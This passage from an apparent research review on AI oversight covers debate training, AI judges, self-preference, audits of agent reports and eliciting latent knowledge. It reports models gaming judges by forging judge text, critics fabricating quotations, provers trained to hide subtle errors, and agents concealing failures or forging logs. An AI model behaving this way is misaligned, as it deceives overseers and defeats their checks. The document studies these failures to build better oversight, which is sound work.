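Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, came closest to such a test, but they used an AI judge instead of human raters. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to play two roles. As the solver, it answered a competition-style mathematics question, and as the critic, it commented on the solver's answer. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged eight times whether the answer was correct. If it approved the answer six times, the solver received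 a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them to set the rewards.

Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. It added text written to look as if it came from the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

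With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held up, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver trained on the right answers. Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the solver, so slower training might explain part of the delay in the judge's decline.

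The critic, however, learned some bad habits. Early in training it often conceded that an answer was right, but by the end it rarely did, although its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of the questions. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fifty words, the critic routinely invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question.

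In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote so much that it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Limits of up to 150 words worked here, but they left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

A critic can raise many false alarms and still help to train a good solver. If the judge approves 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, the solver still gets more reward on average for being right. In one experiment, the researchers told the critic to lead the weakened judge to the wrong conclusion. The critic kept inventing flaws throughout training and the judge became less accurate, yet the solver improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. A rater who needs the right verdict on a particular piece of work can't rely on this averaging.

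The critic learned to classify answers reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent or too hard to persuade for the critic to learn from. Even under the second reward, a false argument would be rewarded as much as a true one if both led to the correct verdict.

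### Shared errors without any incentive

A critic with nothing to gain can still mislead a rater if it shares the evaluated model's mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right or both wrong on 82% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Suppose they actually match on 91%. A common measure, error consistency, compares this excess agreement with the largest excess possible:

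(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

The two models are then both wrong on 5.5% of the questions. If one reviews the other's answers using only its own knowledge, it is also wrong on 55% of the questions the other got wrong, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. This makes the reviewer much less useful, even though both models are as accurate as before.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure by using the probabilities models assign to their answers and counting different wrong answers as disagreement. Nine models then judged other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, it was between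 0.35 and 0.65.

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged 71% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to be correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the small Qwen model was right less often on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, against 51% for Llama). Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar errors. If that trend has continued, replacing one leading model with another as the critic may help less than it seems.

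Models may also favour text because it is their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare news summaries. If two models are unbiased and one prefers its own summaries to the other's 60% of the time, the other should prefer its own 40% of the time. In every pair of models, the two figures added up to more than 100%, so at least one model was favouring itself.

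Fine-tuning that made a model better at recognising its own summaries also made it favour them more. In one of the two collections of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 even preferred the competing summary when the labels were swapped to present it as their own. The swap had no clear effect in the other collection or on Llama 2.

Some of this preference is justified, because a strong model's answers are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers to separate justified from harmful preference. Much of the self-preference of capable models was justified. But when stronger models were wrong, they favoured their own answers more than weaker models did. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before judging reduced this harmful preference. The cases where a strong model is wrong are rarer, but they matter most to a rater who relies on self-critique,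 because that is when she needs an objection.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models ranked medical answers from their own family higher than outside judges did. Telling the models which model had written each answer reduced this bias by about 8%, so hiding the names would be a poor safeguard. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found some self-preference in all of them, but little in GPT-4o.

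*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns judgements of feedback, which is closer to critique. Compared with other judges, Gemma and Llama models favoured feedback from their own families by 3.80% and 2.63%, while a Qwen model rated its own family's feedback 2.78% less favourably. A critic from the same family as the evaluated model may therefore be too lenient, but developers can't assume so without testing.

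Shared errors and bad incentives need different remedies. A critic built on a different model may catch errors that models related to the evaluated one miss. But rewarding that critic whenever the rater approves the work gives it the same incentive to hide failures as the assistant it replaced. Researchers could tell the two causes apart by training copies of one model on different rewards and having each copy assess the same work. Errors caused by the reward should differ between copies, while errors from the underlying model should appear in all of them.

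### Whether an equally capable critic is enough

The strongest argument for critics is that a model capable of hiding a flaw is also capable of finding one. If a critic is rewarded for exposing the evaluated model's errors, the rater only has to follow their dispute and no longer has to be as capable as either model. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) argues that competing models have an incentive to discover and explain flaws that the judge would overlook. This should keep working as models improve, provided that they get better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them. The stable accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment supports this view, since the critic helped even though it was far from honest.

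*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate without training the models for it. On programming problems and visual puzzles, a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 percentage points with three of five pairs of models and had no benefit with the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge both treated its view as a claim to verify and did not merely summarize it.

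The best argument against relying on raters' approval is that nothing in this kind of training makes an assistant report what raters can't check. Accurate and inaccurate reports earn the same reward if they look the same to the rater. An assistant that learns to be accurate where raters can check may also be accurate elsewhere, but its training reward would be just as high if it learned to be accurate only where they can check.

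When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, skill at convincing the judge transferred to new questions better than skill at mathematics did, which gives some reason to worry. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to the question.

A critic doesn't solve this problem if the rater can't check its claims either. Suppose a second assistant reviews the same 100 installations, 60 of which failed, and earns reward whenever the rater rejects one. It reports failure all 100 times while the original assistant still reports success, so the rater learns nothing from their disagreement and still does best by rejecting everything. But if the second assistant can name a command that shows whether CUDA is installed, and she can run it herself, she can approve the 40 sound installations and reject the rest.

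## Checks on what an assistant reports

A rater cannot test most claims about a long run by running a command, so developers need other ways to catch an assistant that leaves things out, makes things up or flatters.

### Quotations that a program can match

The easiest check is meant to catch made-up evidence. The assistant must support each claim with a verbatim quotation from the log and a link to the line, and a program searches the log for exactly that text. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, built such a tool for an experiment in which AI models argued about a story that the judges could not read. The tool marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word and as unverified otherwise, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Without the tool, a model defending a wrong answer could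 have made up a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge could not have found out.

Matching a quotation to the log proves that the words are there, but not that they are a fair selection. Suppose an agent runs nine checks and all pass, then it edits a configuration file and reruns them, and two fail. An assistant could still accurately quote "9 passed, 0 failed" from the log. A link to the quoted line helps if the rater reads on as far as the second results. A program could also search for later runs of the same command, but someone has to think of each such rule.

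Experiments with a single advocate show how much harm selective reporting can do. In consultancy, a judge questions one model that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts in which human judges had chosen wrongly and found that the most common error was failing to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier study and points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. A rater with a state summary is also in much the same position.

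Matching quotations against the log also does not catch false information in the log itself. The forged command results that METR found would pass this check, because the forged text is in the log.

### When silence counts as bad news

A rater can counter selective evidence if she knows what the assistant could have shown her. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently worked out why in 1981. They considered a sender who can prove good news and can stay silent, but cannot lie. Jiang (2023), in *Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding*, illustrates Grossman's version with firms whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

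1. If all firms stayed silent, investors would value each at 1/2, so firms worth more than 1/2 gain by proving their value.
2. Silence now means a value below 1/2. Investors value silent firms at 1/4, so those worth between 1/4 and 1/2 disclose too.
3. Investors now value silent firms at 1/8, and those worth between 1/8 and 1/4 disclose.

This continues until every firm has disclosed. Nobody has to force them, because at each step the best firm still silent loses by being taken for an average silent firm.

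The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a hundred installations, of which 40 succeeded and the assistant reported success every time. An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, and zero normally means success. Suppose the computer, not the agent, records the exit codes, and a program confirms any code that the assistant quotes. If the rater approves only installations with a confirmed zero, the assistant gains by quoting the code for all 40 successes and has no confirmed zero to quote for the 60 failures. She approves the 40 and rejects the 60 without error, even though the assistant is still rewarded for her approval.

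This stops working when the rater doesn't know whether the evidence exists. Suppose 80 of 100 installations succeed, but the computer recorded exit codes for only half of the successes and half of the failures, and she can't tell which. The assistant shows her 40 zeros. The other 60 cases are 40 successes without a record, 10 failures without a record, and 10 failures whose codes the assistant withheld. Two-thirds of these 60 are successes, so she makes fewer errors by approving them all than by rejecting them all, and she misses all 20 failures. If a program made the assistant state the exit code for every installation or state that none exists, she would catch 10 of the 20.

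A mandatory form therefore works better than voluntary disclosure, but only for the items on it. A rater who sees seven passed checks can't ask about the other two unless she knows there were nine, and she can't ask about a backup she never knew existed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) concerns another exception, in which the sender is unsure what the audience wants. An assistant that can't tell whether a rater would welcome or resent the deletion of old files doesn't know which evidence the rater would view favorably.

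The exit code can also mislead. An installer may return zero even if the software doesn't work, and an agent can wrap the installer in a script that always returns zero. A full list of commands, also recorded by the computer, would let the suspicious rater in the CUDA example see whether the agent had stopped after the drivers.

### Planting faults to measure what goes unreported

Quotations and forms test single claims. To learn how often an assistant leaves out something important, a developer can insert a known fault into each run in a random sample, have the assistant report on those runs as usual, and count the reports that don't mention the fault.

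Suppose the assistant misses 6 of 60 planted faults. The estimated miss rate is 10%, but 60 cases are few. A standard 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of faults and z is 1.96. With p = 0.1 and n = 60, it runs from 4.7% to 20.1%. Even if the assistant had found all 60 faults, the interval would extend to 6%.

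If the assistant has reported 90 real faults in ordinary runs and its miss rate is m, it has probably overlooked about 90 · m / (1 − m) more. That is 10 faults at the estimated rate, but between 4 and 23 across the interval. The audit does not estimate the rate of false alarms, which would require runs that experts had confirmed to be sound.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, as they were for Mahmud's hardware reviewers. An assistant trained on planted bugs, as CriticGPT was, might do especially well in an audit that uses planted faults. Realistic faults are also harder to plant in agent runs than in short programs. If an auditor edits one line of a log to show that the agent deleted a backup, a later line may still list the backup, and the contradiction reveals the fault. It is more realistic to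 cause the fault while the agent is working and let the log record what follows.

Deliberately hidden faults are a bigger problem, because an agent can choose the kinds of fault the assistant tends to miss, and an average miss rate doesn't account for that. Suppose all six missed faults were deletions inside scripts, and the assistant caught everything else. An agent that had learned to put its deletions inside scripts could escape notice almost every time. The developer should therefore look at which faults the assistant missed as well as how many.

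### Inspecting a few runs completely

Instead of planting faults, developers can have experts inspect a random sample of ordinary runs in full. This reveals faults that occur naturally, including hidden ones if the experts are skilled enough to find them.

Suppose a rater who reads summaries approves 900 of 1,000 runs, and experts inspect 60 of the approved runs and find 6 flawed. The planted-fault audit had the same numbers, but here they give an estimate of about 90 flawed runs among the 900 approved, with an interval from 42 to 181. If the 100 rejected runs are all flawed, the rater has missed about 90 of 190 flawed runs, or 47%.

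Random inspection can also deter concealment, but only to a limited extent. In the CUDA example, with the penalty r = 1 and the rater's suspicion p_hide = 0.5, an open failure scores −4 and a hidden one scores −2. A full inspection reveals the hidden failure's true value of −5. If these scores serve directly as the agent's reward, the agent does better on average by hiding failures unless inspectors check at least two-thirds of the runs. If they check only 5%, a discovered concealment has to score below −42 to make hiding worse on average than failing openly.

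The expensive judgements can also serve as training data, which Lang and colleagues suggest as a remedy for partial observation. They cite *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024), which studies how to divide a labelling budget between expensive, reliable labels and cheap, unreliable ones. In its main experiments, a reliable label cost $1 in an invented currency and an unreliable one $0.10. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned Llama-3 8B first on the cheap labels and then on the reliable ones, and tested it on two-way classification questions made from three reading and common-sense datasets.

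| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a small budget, the developer can't buy enough reliable labels to train the model, so a larger number of cheap, lower-quality ones works better. With a large budget, it is best to buy only reliable labels. With a budget in between, it is better to train mostly on cheap labels at first, then spend the remaining money on reliable ones once the model has learned most of what it can from the cheap ones. With a budget of $257, nine in ten labels were cheap, but they used only about half the money.

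Mallen and Belrose also tried using the reliable labels on the examples where the half-trained model was least certain. At $257 this gave 79% instead of 77%, a difference within the margin of error. Developers who chose runs to inspect this way could not use them as a random sample to estimate how many approvals were wrong. They might also miss concealed failures, which can look like clear successes.

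The cheap labels in this study came from a small language model, not from people with a partial view. Raters who approve every log that shows no errors would make the same mistake throughout the cheap labels, and the experiment did not test whether a few full inspections could correct it.

### Assistants that argue against each other

Debate is meant to counter omission by giving a second assistant a reason to bring up what the first left out. The two assistants argue for opposing answers over several rounds, and a judge picks an answer. For an agent run, one assistant could argue that the run succeeded and the other that it failed, both quoting from the log.

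Khan and colleagues tested this with 21 people, chosen from 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their choices well. The models could read a science-fiction story, while the judges saw only a question about it, two possible answers, and the arguments with their verified quotations. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19, on which people hold strong prior beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for trials on little-known science and technology, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half of the participants in each condition to start with a false general belief about the topic. Each person judged one item, and Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

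| Human judges | Change in accuracy with debate | Change with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | +28 points (60% → 88%) | +18 points (60% → 78%) |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | +6.9 points | −1.3 points |
| Carro and colleagues | +16.3 points (41.3% → 57.6%) | −2.5 points (51.3% → 48.8%) |

Debate did better than consultancy in all three trials. The gains were largest where judges did not have the story and the models could prove what was in it. Even a lone consultant helped a good deal under those conditions. In the 2026 trial, judges were right only 57.6% of the time after a debate, compared with 50% by chance. The debate group also started with lower accuracy than the consultancy group, so the groups' final scores differ by less than their gains. The percentages imply a net gain of 15 correct answers among 92 people.

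Khan and colleagues (2024) and Carro and colleagues (2026) both found that judges' confidence helped predict whether their verdicts were right. In the 2024 experiment, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. In the 2026 experiment, verdicts given with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold. Developers could accept confident verdicts and send the rest for full inspection. Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several people who had read the same debate. With majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not help.

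The results for AI judges are less consistent. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate, consultancy and unaided answers on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Debate clearly beat unaided answers only where the judge could not see the source text, and letting the judge read the text worked at least as well as debate. The researchers also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to an assistant writing its own report. Judges then accepted its wrong choices as readily as its right ones. When a second model argued the other side, judges accepted far fewer wrong choices and slightly fewer right ones, which means fewer missed flaws but a few more false alarms.

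*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that in the three pairs of models that benefited from a critic, judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often, and false alarms hardly changed. Further rounds of argument had no measurable effect, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaces human judges with a small model therefore can't assume that debate will help it.

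Khan and colleagues generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. AI judges became more accurate when both debaters did this and less accurate when a lone consultant did. In a debate, the side with the truth gained more from the extra persuasiveness. The researchers warn that this result may depend on verified evidence, and that their models had already been trained towards honesty. In DeepMind's fact-checking study, showing raters a debate made no significant difference.

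### Training against a model that tries to mislead

Debate gives the judge two sides to compare, but a rater usually receives one report. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check without an opponent present. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and two models from the GPT-4 family. The prover wrote solutions, and a much smaller verifier scored how likely they were to be correct. Each round of training had two stages:

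1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned by reinforcement to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that did.

In the version that worked best, a solution with an above-average verifier score earned that score if it matched its role (correct for the helpful role, incorrect for the sneaky one) and lost the same amount if it didn't. Every other solution received −1. The sneaky role kept showing the verifier new kinds of deception, so the helpful role had to write solutions that differed visibly from convincing nonsense.

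People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, they judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained model's and were correct much more often. A prover rewarded only for correct answers solved even more problems, but people judged its work less accurately, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues call the loss of performance that comes with checkable solutions a "legibility tax".

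The sneaky solutions changed in the opposite direction. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones often had a single subtle flaw, such as a sentence turned into the wrong equation. People became worse at spotting the errors in a pilot study, which the researchers call potentially flawed. A model trained this way could plant faults that are harder to find for an audit, and the paper suggests using one to produce training data for critics. It would also be good at misleading people if anyone used it outside the laboratory.

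The method depended on the difference in size between the two models. Training became unstable when the verifier had been pretrained with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the two models were the same size, the verifier stopped becoming more robust and people found the solutions hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. The method also needs known answers during training, so to use it for state summaries, developers would need many runs whose real outcomes they had established by other means.

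### Asking the model what happened

The simplest check may be to ask the agent whether anything went wrong. The agent has often seen evidence that the rater has not, and a truthful answer would make most of the other checks unnecessary. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train a model to answer truthfully.

In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions, and the system carries out the actions whose forecast looks best to people. Some series of actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast the camera image correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal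 computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

The developers can train the reporter only on situations in which people know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms and answers truthfully. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. In every training situation that people understand correctly, the two give the same answer and earn the same reward. They differ only when the video misleads people, which is when the developers need the reporter.

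Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse, because training then favours a reporter that repeats them. Suppose people label 1,000 situations and get 20 wrong. The human simulator reproduces all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 980 and so scores lower.

The same choice arises with the CUDA log. If the agent hid a failed installation, a direct translator reports that CUDA failed. A human simulator reports what the rater would conclude from a log that doesn't show the failure, which is that the agent probably stopped after installing the drivers. More cameras or more detailed logs reduce the number of situations that fool people. Christiano and colleagues think these additions are worthwhile but don't want to rely on them, because developers would have to keep adding sensors while the system searched for ways around them.

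Full inspections can supply some of the missing cases. If raters approved a run and experts later found a hidden failure, the two reporters give different answers about that run, and training on the experts' finding penalises the one that simulates the raters. But a reporter could then learn to predict the experts' conclusions, and it would mislead developers about any failure the experts also miss. Christiano and colleagues consider several richer training sets and argue that none solves the problem in the worst case. They also consider ways to make training favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the data, and find those insufficient.

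In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year. In 2024 Lang and colleagues still called the problem unsolved, and added that the questioner must be able to translate the model's concepts into human ones. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes asking the model what it thinks as the most common approach, but notes that this can't guarantee access to what the model knows.

Some experimental results are more encouraging than the worst-case argument. Mallen and Belrose build on 2023 work by Burns and colleagues, who found that large pretrained models often lean towards correct answers even when many of their training labels are wrong. A model that only imitated its labels would not do this. However, the wrong labels came from smaller models, and a large model may depart more easily from those than from the consistent mistakes of people who all saw the same misleading log.

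Probes on a model's internal activations don't rely on what the model writes, but developers still need correct labels. If a developer trains a probe on raters' verdicts, and the model represents both what happened and what a rater would think happened, the probe may pick up what the rater would think. To find out which one the probe detects, the developer needs runs where the two differ and someone has established the truth.
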